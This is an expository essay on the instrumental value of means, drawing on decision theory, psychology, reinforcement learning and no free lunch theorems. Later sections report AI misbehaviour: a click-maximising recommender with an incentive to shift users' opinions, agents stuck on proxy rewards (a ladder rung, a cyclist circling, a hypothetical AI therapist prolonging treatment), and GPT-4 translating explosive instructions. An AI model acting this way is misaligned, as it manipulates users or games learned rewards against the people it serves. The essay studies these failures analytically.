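The same trick works on means. Suppose someone hits a nail with a sponge when there is a hammer beside him. If we include the sponge in the outcome and give the highest utility to having hit the nail with a sponge, he is maximising utility, and no hammer could replace the sponge because using a hammer would produce a different outcome. But the sponge is special to his end only because we wrote it into the end. We learn nothing from this about sponges, or even about whether he cares which tool he uses.

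Broome proposed two ways to stop this. The first is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but require a person to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them makes a preference rational. In Maurice's case, both proposals require us to decide whether it is rational to care about looking cowardly. If it isn't, he can't use his fear of looking cowardly to excuse his circular preferences.

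For the traveller, either rule would probably allow the distinction between arriving by sea and arriving by air, since one journey may make her sick and the other may frighten her. But if she has no use for the serial number painted on the plane and can't say why it would matter, Broome would not let her treat two flights that differ only in that number as outcomes that differ in value. A distinction is easier to justify for the man who prefers his grandfather's knife to an equally sharp one, because it seems quite reasonable to care about something one's grandfather owned.

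Broome's answer is a problem for followers of Hume, or at least for those whom Mamou calls moderate Humeans. They think that any preference is rational, however odd, so long as it is consistent with the person's other preferences. Broome argued that to keep the consistency requirement from being empty, they would have to admit that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which they deny.

James Dreier tried to rescue them by asking what Maurice cares about. Suppose Maurice imagines comparing mountaineering with staying at home after turning down Rome. If he prefers staying at home, then what he turned down did matter to him, and his original choices make sense. If he never noticed the circle, or noticed it but didn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, his preferences are irrational. On Dreier's view, it doesn't matter whether other people think his concern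 is worth having.

Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome, because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices form the same circle as Maurice's. Yet she would rather go skiing than stay at home whatever her other options were. She therefore fails Dreier's test, even though she seems no less reasonable than Maurice.

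The example shows that a better question for Mauricette than Dreier's is whether she prefers mountaineering to visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home. Presumably she does. Mamou anticipates this kind of repair and objects that people would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons to count as rational. That is a fair objection to a general test of rationality, but it is less serious if we only want to know whether one means can replace another for a particular person, since we can usually find out what she would give up to have the one she prefers. The traveller in the table, for example, would accept up to a 15 per cent risk of being stranded to avoid flying.

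Philip Pettit concluded instead that people want options for their properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema because he would enjoy the film, but also wants to stay away because going would disappoint his mother. Pettit thought decision theory therefore needs something outside it to determine when two outcomes are the same. Mamou agrees that the theory is incomplete. It assumes that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the person, and provides no way to check this. If so, the theory can't establish that two means are interchangeable, because someone must first decide which differences between them to include in the description.

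### Jeffrey's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided part of this problem in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by dropping Savage's division between acts, states and outcomes. All of them are propositions, which may be true or false, and each proposition has a desirability. "I take the ferry" and "I arrive by Monday" are the same kind of thing, except that the traveller can make the first true if she chooses. If *s* ranges over a set of possibilities exactly one of which is true, the desirability of an act *A* is

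des(*A*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *A*) · des(*A* and *s*),

where *P*(*s* | *A*) is the probability of *s* given that she does *A*.

The formula gives the same numbers as before. Taking the ferry has desirability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and taking the plane has desirability 0.85. But this time we don't have to redescribe the outcomes to include the ferry, because the last term is the desirability of *A* and *s* together, which already covers both taking the ferry and arriving. If the traveller doesn't care how she travels, that is a fact about her desires. She finds arriving by ferry exactly as desirable as arriving by plane. Flying with one airline is also no longer the same act by definition as flying with the other. "I fly with the first airline" and "I fly with the second" are different propositions, and they tie only if she finds them equally desirable.

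The value of the end can now also depend on the means. Suppose that if the traveller arrives, she is equally likely to have come by sea or by air. The desirability of arriving is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925. If she hears that the ferry company has closed, it falls to 0.85, because she now knows she could arrive only by air. Dewey, who thought that nobody could judge an end without considering the means, would probably have liked this result. But the calculation requires the traveller to assign a probability to her own future choice. Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense. The encyclopedia notes that James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended them.

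In Jeffrey's theory a proposition can also change its role. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, points out that the same option can be a consequence at one time, an act at another and part of the state later. When the traveller buys her ticket, being on board is a consequence she hopes for. On the quay, boarding is an act she can choose. An hour later, when she wonders whether to take a seasickness pill, being on board is part of the state.

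Jeffrey's theory makes it easy to value a means for itself, but it makes it hard to distinguish means from mere signs of success. Joyce (2022) explains in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that the theory advises people to choose acts that would be good evidence that desirable results will follow, and that critics object that evidence isn't the same as causation. Their usual example is Newcomb's problem. A person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty.

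Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and measure desirability in dollars. Taking only the closed box has a desirability of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both has a desirability of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. By Jeffrey's formula, she should therefore leave the $1,000 behind. But the $1,000,000 is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way she would be $1,000 richer if she took both. By Savage's theory, she should take both if the states describe what is in the closed box, which her choice can't affect.

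Some philosophers accept the first answer. Jeffrey came to think that such cases were a problem for his theory, and Skyrms reports that he tried to deal with them by requiring an act to be ratifiable. Roughly, this means that the act would still be the best choice once the person had chosen it. Leaving the $1,000 behind is good evidence that the million is in the box, but it isn't a means to the million, because it doesn't cause the money to be there, form part of its being there or remove any obstacle to its being there. So an act can have the highest desirability in Jeffrey's theory without being a suitable means to the result that makes it desirable.

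### What goes into the table

Savage considered the objection that a person who knew the state might still not know what an act would lead to. The man making the omelette might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage replied that there are then four states rather than two, since the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelette. If the traveller were worried about the ferry's hull, she could likewise treat "calm sea and sound hull" as one state and "calm sea and leaking hull" as another.

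The soundness of a ferry's hull is an intrinsic property that makes the ferry a suitable means of crossing. In Savage's theory, we can include it in the description of the world, along with the weather, or build it into the function that maps a calm sea to the ferry's arrival. Either way, it affects the choice only through where the traveller ends up and what happens to her on the way. Taking either of two ferries with quite different hulls would be the same act if both arrived in the same states of the world and gave her the same sort of crossing.

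Decision theory doesn't refute the idea that means need an intrinsic fit, though. Someone has to know that ferries float and sponges don't drive nails before he can fill in the table, and applying the formula won't correct his mistakes. Nor does the formula determine whether an end has many means or only one. If every end could be achieved in just one way, a decision theorist could still write down the acts, states and outcomes and calculate expected utilities as usual. The person would achieve her end in only one row, as the traveller does when a storm stops the ferry. If the end is to play a sonata, any row that achieves it must include playing the notes, which is a constitutive means.

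The theory does rule out a preference for one means over another that is based on nothing in the outcomes. If the traveller insists that the plane is a more fitting way to reach an island than the ferry, we can ask her what difference this makes. She may mention the plane's reliability in storms, which the table already includes, or her shame at arriving by boat, which Savage would let her add. If she agrees that the plane and the ferry would arrive in the same states of the world, and that she cares about no other difference between them, the formula will give them the same score.

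## What a means is worth

A traveller who can fly to her island in any weather loses nothing if the ferry stops running. If the airline then closes too, she can't get there at all. The worth of a means to someone therefore depends on her alternatives, and expected utility gives a simple way to measure it.

### With it and without it

Take the expected utility of the best plan a person could follow if she had the means, and subtract the expected utility of the best plan she could follow if she didn't. The instrumental value of a means *m* is then

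W(*m*) = max EU with *m* available − max EU without *m*.

If the traveller cares only about arriving, her best plan scores 1 when she can fly, 0.9 when she can only sail and 0 when she can do neither.

| Means | Best plan with it | Best plan without it | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, when the ferry runs | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Plane, when there is no ferry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ferry, when the plane flies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
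| Ferry, when there is no plane | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Plane and ferry together | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same plane, making the same flight, is worth ten times as much to her when the ferry is out of service.

The separate values of two means don't always add up to the value of the pair. With both services running, the plane is worth 0.1 to the traveller and the ferry 0, but the two together are worth 1, because each makes up for the loss of the other. When two means need each other, the separate values add up to more than the value of the pair. If her only way across is a reliable motorboat that won't start without fuel, the boat and the fuel are each worth 1, but together they are still worth only 1. Someone who wants shares that do add up could introduce the means one at a time and average what each adds over the possible orders, which game theorists call its Shapley value. The plane adds 1 if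 it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after the ferry, so its average is 0.55, and the ferry's is 0.45. These averages may be a fair way to divide credit, but the traveller would be foolish to give up 0.45 to keep a ferry she isn't going to use.

A perfectly suited means can therefore be worth nothing. A second airline to the island, with planes just as safe and punctual as the first's, adds nothing to what the traveller can achieve. A leaky rowing boat with one chance in five of getting across would be worth 0.2 to her if she had no other way to go. The second airline is still better suited to the journey than the rowing boat, as a defender of intrinsic fit could point out, but she can't work out from that what she should give up to have either of them.

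The doctor's superfluous second drug is also worth exactly 0, which is why even the slightest trouble is enough to rule it out.

A means can achieve its end even when it is worth nothing. If the traveller takes the ferry on a calm day, it carries her to the island, although she could have flown. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) builds on von Wright's idea that to act is to interfere with the course of nature. On his view, we find out what an action brought about by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had left things alone. If the traveller had stayed on the quay, she wouldn't have arrived, so sailing brought about her arrival. The difference formula instead compares sailing with her best alternative, which was to fly. We need von Wright's comparison to explain how she got there and the difference formula to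 decide whether to subsidise the ferry.

The formula normally can't give a negative number, because a person can leave a means unused. The exception is when merely having an option changes the outcomes for someone. For example, Mauricette's trip to Rome is spoiled if she could have stayed at home, so she would enjoy the trip more if staying at home were impossible.

Decision analysts use the same subtraction to measure the value of information and the value of control. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) trace the first to Howard (1966) and the second to Shachter (1986). A variable has value of information if a decision-maker could do better by learning it before she chooses, and value of control if she could do better by setting it herself. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) likewise defines an "intervention incentive"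 by comparing the best policy with control of a variable to the best policy without it.

Substitutes can make even these worthless. Power over the weather would be worth 0.1 to a traveller who could only sail, but nothing to one who could also fly and didn't mind it. A forecast would be useless to her too, since she would fly whatever the weather. If she dislikes flying, so that arriving by air is worth only 0.85, she takes the ferry when she has no forecast and scores 0.9. With a perfect forecast, she sails if the sea will be calm and flies if it won't, which scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.985. The forecast is now worth 0.085, but it would be worth nothing if either service closed, because she would have no choice to make.

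### Several uses and open options

Van Berkel and colleagues point out that a knife can open a parcel and peel an apple. Suppose someone wants to do both, and each is worth 1 to her. If she has no other tools, the knife is worth 2. If she also has scissors, it is worth 1, since she needs it only for the apple. If she has a peeler as well, the knife is worth nothing to her, though it can still do both jobs. So having many uses makes a means more valuable only where nothing else would do the job. The uses must also be compatible. She can use the knife for the parcel and then the apple, but if she spends ten pounds on one thing, she can't spend it on another.

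Suppose the ferry has closed for the winter, and there is a 0.2 chance that the wedding on the island will move to a mainland town. A plane ticket to the island and a train ticket to the town cost the same, and the traveller can afford only one. If she buys the plane ticket today, she has a 0.8 chance of attending the wedding. If she waits until she knows where it is, she will certainly attend. Keeping the money is therefore worth 0.2 more than having the plane ticket, and this difference measures what Simmel called the extra value of being free to choose.

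Choosing after one knows the state *s* is in general at least as good as choosing before:

Σ *P*(*s*) · max *u*(*a*(*s*)) ≥ max Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*a*(*s*)).

On the left, the person picks the best act *a* separately for each state, while on the right she has to pick one act for all of them. The two sides are equal when the same act is best in every state, so flexibility is worth nothing to someone who already knows what she will do. The inequality assumes that the person loses nothing by waiting. If the chance that flights to the island will sell out while the traveller waits is above one in four, she should buy her ticket now.

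A spare means is useful for the same reason. Suppose the ferry is running again, but the pilots may go on strike with probability 0.05, whatever the weather, and the traveller would hear of it in time to sail. Without the ferry, she arrives with probability 0.95. With it, she arrives with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995, so the ferry is worth 0.045 to her even though she expects not to use it. (Some means are useful for almost any end, and these are especially worth keeping in reserve.)

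### The trouble with tomatoes

People's judgments don't always follow this arithmetic. In 2007, Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Arie Kruglanski reported that people judged a means less effective for one goal once they learned that it also served others. According to the blog of the marketing company HubSpot, participants in one experiment read about goals that eating tomatoes could help them achieve, and adding further goals made tomatoes seem less effective for the original one.

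HubSpot calls this the goal dilution effect and connects it with the success of Chrome, which Google advertised for its speed and not for its many other features. One successful browser is weak evidence about how people reason, since Chrome had other advantages. The experiment is better evidence because its participants had read different things about the same food.

Taken at face value, dilution is a mistake. Tomatoes don't do any less for a person's heart because they are also good for her eyes. But people usually have to guess how effective something is, and the number of its uses may be a reasonable clue. For example, a seller who lists nine benefits may not have much confidence in any of them. This inference makes more sense for pocket multi-tools than for vegetables. It may also help explain why exclusive fit seems plausible, since people who expect a thing to work better if it has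 only one job will easily come to think that good means belong to particular ends.

Dugas's *Diluting Identity*, a University of Maryland thesis, examines cases where one goal has several means. It treats the groups people belong to as means to goals such as reducing uncertainty. In two studies, people identified less with a group when they could readily think of other groups that served the same goal. A further study found that people identified less with extreme groups when they had other ways of reducing uncertainty, because the groups then seemed less useful. This is much closer to how people should value means under the difference formula. A club that is someone's only source of company is worth more to her than the same club would be in a town with twenty others. If she valued the club less after moving to such a town, she would be mistaken only if she concluded that it had become worse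 company.

People also seem to look for means that serve several goals at once. Köpetz (2007), in *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, predicted that someone with several goals in mind would concentrate on the few means that advance all of them, so her favourite means to one goal would depend on what else she wanted. Köpetz, Faber and colleagues (2011), in *The multifinality constraints effect*, investigated this narrowing in five experiments. The traveller behaves this way if she also wants sea air, because only the ferry then gives her everything she wants. So a person can value a means because it serves two goals and still think it serves each of them less well.

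Another finding is harder to reconcile with the formula. UCLA Anderson Review's *Free Shipping* describes six experiments by Franklin Shaddy and Ayelet Fishbach, in which people invested less time and money in something when they saw it as a prerequisite for a further goal. A runner might put less into a diet if she thinks of it only as a way to run five kilometres in 24 minutes. Yet if she can't run that fast without the diet, she won't reach her goal if she gives it up. Some discount is still reasonable, because she also has to train. If reaching the goal is worth 10 to her and she puts the effort of the remaining training at 6, the diet is worth at most 4.

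### Telling whether something is a means

The formula measures what a means would be worth to an agent, but an observer may want to know whether the agent is actually using something as a means. This question matters in practice for machine-learning systems, which can affect many things while pursuing a goal. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what she clicks on. The designers want to know whether the system has an incentive to change her opinions.

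Everitt and colleagues represent such a case as a diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility, and the rest for other facts. To test whether a variable *X* is a means, they start from an optimal decision and change *X* to the value it would have had under some other decision, leaving the optimal decision's other effects in place. If this changes the expected utility, and would do so whichever optimal decision they started from, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X*.

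Suppose the traveller flies. To test whether being on the plane is a means for her, we take her off the plane, as she would have been had she chosen the ferry, but keep everything else as it was. She is then on neither, and her utility falls from 1 to 0, so being on the plane is a means for her. The fall is much larger than the plane's worth of 0.1 because she can't catch the ferry instead in this test, whereas under the difference formula she can make a new plan.

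When two airlines are equally good, flying with either is optimal. A seat with one airline matters if she flies with that airline but makes no difference if she flies with the other, so the test finds no incentive concerning either airline's seat. It does find an incentive concerning being on some flight, which the two means have in common, because she is on one whichever optimal decision she makes and would be stranded without it.

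An incentive of this kind is possible only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision through *X* to utility. In the recommender's diagram, such a path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to her clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing it by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system would then gain nothing by changing her opinions, provided that the predictions concern the person she was before she saw the posts. The user's original opinions need no such protection because, although controlling them would be valuable to the system, its decision comes too late to affect them.

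The path criterion uses only the arrows, so designers can apply it before they know any of the numbers. For the same reason, it can't show which of two incentives is stronger, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

An incentive to influence something isn't quite the same as a reason for having acted. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome by doing *a* if some other action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if he could have had the money without it. He didn't intend to destroy the car, though he knew the fire would do so, because he would still have started the fire if the car was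 guaranteed to be destroyed anyway.

Intermediate steps count as intended too. A robot that sets out to fetch coffee intends to acquire the beans, because it could skip that step if someone else were certain to supply them.

Some actions have several reasons, none sufficient on its own. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes. Suppose each benefit is worth 1 and the gift costs her 1.5, so giving leaves her with 1.5. If she could keep her money and still get one of the benefits, she would have only 1, so she would still give. If she could keep it and get any two, she would have 2, so she would not give. The full definition therefore uses the smallest sets of outcomes that, if she could have them without giving, would make keeping the money at least as good. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, but the newsletter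 the charity also sends her does not.

In symbols, the outcomes *Y* explain why an agent chose policy π over policy π′ if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with *Y* fixed as π would have made it),

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. Ward and colleagues apply the same condition to circumstances, so an agent can intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. Suppose we ask why the traveller flew rather than sailed. The ferry would have been just as good if it had been guaranteed to arrive in a storm, so what she intended, compared with sailing, was to arrive in a storm. Storms have a probability of 0.1, which is also what the plane is worth to her when the ferry runs. Compared with staying at home, she intended to arrive in any weather.

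This definition depends on what the agent believes and wants, which is hard to find out about a machine. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version based only on behaviour. An observer changes the world so that an outcome is guaranteed and checks whether the system then acts differently. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One system had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin right in front of it, the system still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin hadn't been its reason for going there. A system that had trained with coins in many places did change course.

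The behavioural test can give the wrong result if the observer changes more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him, because it refused once he no longer needed teaching. A likelier explanation is that his remark drew attention to what the text was about.

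### When a means earns the reward of an end

Final and instrumental value have close counterparts in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. A state's reward is what being in that state is worth now. Its value also includes the rewards the agent can expect later if it acts as well as possible from there. An airport lounge may have little reward but a high value for someone whose flight is about to board.

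Means and ends are easy to confuse when one learns what people want by watching them choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

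Marklund and colleagues show how much harm the confusion can do in an environment with only three states. In the common state, the agent gets a reward of 0. If it tries to move on, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward *M* and then sends the agent back to the common state. The instrumental goal is an excellent means, because the agent can't reach the terminal goal without it and can always move from it to the terminal goal in a single step.

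Suppose that ε = 0.01 and *M* = 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. A round therefore takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, and the average reward per step is

ε(*M* − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.99 / 1.02 ≈ 0.97.

This average is the best the agent can do. Since the agent can go on collecting rewards forever, Marklund and colleagues measure a state's value by how far its future rewards exceed the average. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, the lowest of any state, and the terminal goal has a reward of 100. But if we set the value of the common state at 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97 and the terminal goal about 99, so the means is almost as valuable as the end.

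Suppose the agent learns a reward that is 95 per cent true reward and 5 per cent value. The learned reward is still 0 in the common state and nearly 100 at the terminal goal, but at the instrumental goal it is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97 ≈ 3.9. The agent collects 3.9 per step by staying at the instrumental goal. If it moved on, it would collect about 3.9 + 100 every 102 steps, or roughly 1 per step. So it goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible, whereas it would have earned 0 by staying in the common state.

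The person who wanted the terminal goal loses 1.97 per step, and would lose more with a larger *M* because she would be missing a larger reward. With these numbers, mixing in value at any level above about 2 per cent causes the same collapse. Marklund and colleagues prove that a degree of confusion of at least β always causes it if ε is below β/3 and *M* is above 9/β². For β = 0.05, *M* must be above 3,600, so their conditions are much stricter than necessary here.

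The result depends on the terminal goal being hard to revisit. If the agent could leave the common state half the time it tried, it would get stuck only if value made up more than about 58 per cent of the learned reward. The result also depends on the agent being able to stay at the instrumental goal and collect the learned reward at every step. If it had to move on, it would behave perfectly even if the learned reward consisted entirely of value. So a person can treat a means as an end without much harm, as long as she can't linger over it. Dewey's pupils, who should enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, are probably safe, since few of them will keep doing it to the exclusion of everything else.

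Marklund and colleagues also explain how a system might learn such a reward. In a common method, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour, and the algorithm is designed on the assumption that she prefers the one with more reward. But she may well prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. If the stretches are single steps and the comparisons link all the states, the algorithm then learns the value function plus a constant, which is complete confusion. This is enough to trap the agent at the instrumental goal when ε = 0.01 and *M* is above about 1.01. With longer stretches, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

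Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained a system on this game with a reward learned from people's judgments, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could keep collecting the learned reward on the rung indefinitely, but it could finish the level only once. Hand-written rewards can have the same fault. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination, and it rode in circles.

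Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state environment, and they expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for real systems. Their most realistic example, which is hypothetical, involves therapy for compulsive hand-washing. A therapist may first ask a patient to delay washing for a minute, then for longer. An AI therapist that had learned to value these short delays for themselves might keep arranging them forever, since a cured patient would stop coming. The company would surely notice and correct this, but Marklund and colleagues think the system might then start to value some other intermediate step instead.

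Designers can avoid this and still reward progress. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policies are best. Roughly, the agent gains credit when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same credit when it falls back. The cyclist would then gain nothing by riding in circles, and the climber would earn credit for reaching the top rung but not for standing on it.

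## Why no search method suits every problem

An agent looking for the best way to reach its end needs a method of searching its options for those that score highly on some measure, and this search method is itself a means. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. This is the best-known mathematical result on the subject, and it seems to rule out a search method as general as a saw, which can serve many projects because it contributes only the cutting.

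### What the theorem assumes

Suppose there is a finite set of points to search, and each point has a score from a finite range. An objective function is one way of assigning scores to all the points. A search method checks the score of one point at a time, using all the points and scores so far to choose the next point.

The method can learn a point's score only by trying it, so the problem is a black box. It never tries the same point twice, or if it does, the repeats don't count. Its performance can be any measure that depends only on the scores it has found and the order in which it found them, so time spent calculating doesn't matter. Finally, the average gives every possible objective function equal weight. Under these conditions, for any two methods *a* and *b* and any sequence *d* of *m* scores,

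Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where each sum runs over all the objective functions *f*.

Averaged over all functions, hill climbing, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring point, is no better at finding a high score than choosing points at random. Hill descending, which keeps moving to the worst neighbouring point, does just as well as both, although it looks like a terrible way to find a high score.

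The proof works because, averaged over all functions, past scores don't help predict the next one. Suppose a climber has found nine scores, each higher than the last. Among all the functions that match those nine scores, just as many give any untried point a low score as a high one.

### Two points and four functions

The smallest interesting case has two points, each scoring 0 or 1, which gives four possible functions. A searcher who wants to find a 1 on the first try can start at either point.

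| Score at point 1 | Score at point 2 | Starting at point 1 | Starting at point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fails | fails |
| 0 | 1 | fails | succeeds |
| 1 | 0 | succeeds | fails |
| 1 | 1 | succeeds | succeeds |

Each method succeeds on two of the four functions. If we remove the function in the third row, where only point 1 scores, starting at point 1 succeeds on one of the remaining three functions and starting at point 2 succeeds on two. Starting at point 2 is now the better method, although the method itself has not changed.

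Wolpert and Macready interpreted this geometrically. The successes of starting at point 2 form the list (0, 1, 0, 1), and the probabilities of the four functions form the list (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1/2. After the removal, the probabilities are (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3), and the same calculation gives 2/3. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and a method performs well to the extent that its arrow lines up with the arrow for the problems. When all problems are equally likely, every method lines up equally well. Specialised algorithms succeed at the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. They attributed this success to years of research that aligned the algorithms with the problems researchers want to solve.

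A search method gains an advantage by fitting a distribution of problems rather than a single problem. Starting at point 2, for example, suits the function where only that point scores and also the function where both points score, so it isn't suited exclusively to either.

The searcher also has to know what the distribution is like. Suppose she learns that one of the four functions is impossible, but not which one. If the missing function is the one where only point 1 scores, she should start at point 2, and if it is the one where only point 2 scores, she should start at point 1. If it is either of the other two, her choice makes no difference. If each of the four is equally likely to be the missing one, her success rate is still 1/2 wherever she starts. Similarly, Wolpert and Macready pointed out that the structure in real problems helps only if it is the kind an algorithm exploits, so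 practitioners can't assume that a favourite algorithm will work just because real problems have structure.

Two search methods that perform equally well on average can still differ in other ways. Wolpert and Macready constructed two methods for searching a space of three points. The first beats the second by a wide margin on a particular function, while the second never beats the first by that much and makes up the difference through smaller wins on other functions. Someone who mainly wants to avoid losing by a wide margin could reasonably prefer the first method, even if she has no idea which problem she will face.

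### A hidden thimble

A child hides a thimble in one of 100 boxes in a row. After each guess, he says how many boxes away it is. A sensible player opens box 1 first. If he says the thimble is 36 boxes away, she opens box 37. This way, she never needs more than two guesses. If she ignored his answers and opened the boxes in a random order, she would need 50.5 guesses on average.

Each hiding place gives a different objective function, but a box always scores higher the closer it is to the thimble. The player's method suits 100 different goals because scores depend on distance in the same way in all of them.

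Now suppose that someone secretly shuffles the answers among the boxes, and the player has to find the box whose answer is zero. If box 1 gives "36", she learns that it isn't the box she wants, but not where to look next. She will need 50.5 guesses on average, whatever order she chooses.

Shuffling a function's scores among the points in every possible way produces a set of functions that is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the scores of any function in the set gives another function in the set. According to the sharpened no free lunch theorem, which *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) summarises, all methods that never revisit a point perform equally well over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed in this way. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, add the condition that each function in the set is equally likely. *Minimal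 Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that closure makes past scores useless because even a searcher who knows exactly which scores remain has no reason to expect one arrangement of them over another.

The restriction on revisiting matters because forgetting which boxes have been opened can make a search slower. A player who picked at random from all the boxes each time would need 100 guesses on average to find the thimble, about twice as many as someone who remembered.

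With two points, the only rearrangement swaps their scores. The full set of four functions is closed under this swap, and so is the pair in which exactly one point scores. Removing only one of that pair breaks the closure, which is why the methods no longer tied.

Closed sets become rare as the space grows. With two points and two possible scores, 7 of the 15 non-empty sets of functions are closed. With four points, only 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint report that in general closed sets are a negligible share of the total. This doesn't settle whether real problems form closed sets, because real problems aren't sets of functions picked at random. A better reason to doubt that they do is that real search spaces usually have neighbourhoods. On a map of a hillside, adjacent squares tend to have similar heights. Shuffling the squares would put cliffs everywhere, and people rarely have to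 search a landscape like that. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* likewise argues that important classes of practical problems are unlikely to be closed.

*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) examined the 24 possible orderings of four items, for which there are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, functions that score each ordering 0 or 1. It found that some groups of algorithms were more efficient than others on certain subsets of these functions, and presented this as a challenge to the theorem's universality. But the sharpened theorem already predicts such differences for subsets that aren't closed.

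### Goals drawn at random

If someone drew a goal completely at random from all the possible ways of scoring the points, the theorem implies that every search method would have the same prospects. The methods would be interchangeable in the sense used for ferries and planes, and the searcher could use whichever took the least computation. So the theorem doesn't show that every goal needs a search method of its own, though it is easy to misread that way. A method needs to fit its goal only when some goals are more likely than others.

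Blind search can sometimes succeed. Suppose that scores run from 1 to 100 and each is equally likely at every point. Any method then has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of finding a perfect score within 100 tries. Wolpert and Macready proposed calculations like this as a benchmark, since there is little reason to think an algorithm suits a real problem if it does no better. Blind search becomes hopeless when good points are extremely rare, such as a single thimble in a billion shuffled boxes.

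Goals drawn this way would also be very unlike the goals people have. If we tossed a coin to score each of 100 boxes 0 or 1, the shortest description of the result would usually be a list of all 100 scores. "Find the thimble" and "arrive by Monday" are short descriptions of goals that would otherwise take enormous lists to write out. A goal that someone can state in a sentence has some structure, though a particular search method may not be able to use it.

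### Looking at a map first

The traveller knows that she wants to reach the island and that ferries cross water but buses don't. She can therefore reject every bus route without trying any, rather than testing journeys until one gets her there.

This takes her outside the theorem's conditions, because her goal is no longer a black box. Wolpert and Macready excluded branch and bound, a technique that uses the scores of incomplete solutions. If a salesman looking for the shortest tour finds that going from London to Aberdeen to Plymouth is already longer than the best complete tour he has found, he can discard every tour that begins that way without measuring them.

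The traveller has fitted her method to her problem, as Wolpert and Macready recommended, but most of what she knows concerns the sea, the boats and the timetable. She could use the same knowledge to reach the island for a funeral instead of a wedding, or to leave it. If an optimiser has to fit something to be competent, that is more likely to be the environment than any one goal.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

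An older theorem appears to say just this. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in some system, such as a control tower responding to the positions of aircraft. The system's event *s* and the regulator's response *r* together determine an outcome *z*. They called a regulator successful if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which they measured by entropy:

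*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*).

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more scattered.

Suppose cold and mild days are equally common. On a cold day, a room reaches 20 degrees with the heater on and 10 with it off. On a mild day, it reaches 30 with the heater on and 20 with it off. A regulator that heats the room only on cold days keeps it at 20 degrees, so the temperature's entropy is zero. If the regulator always heats the room, the temperature is 20 or 30 degrees with equal probability, so its entropy is one bit.

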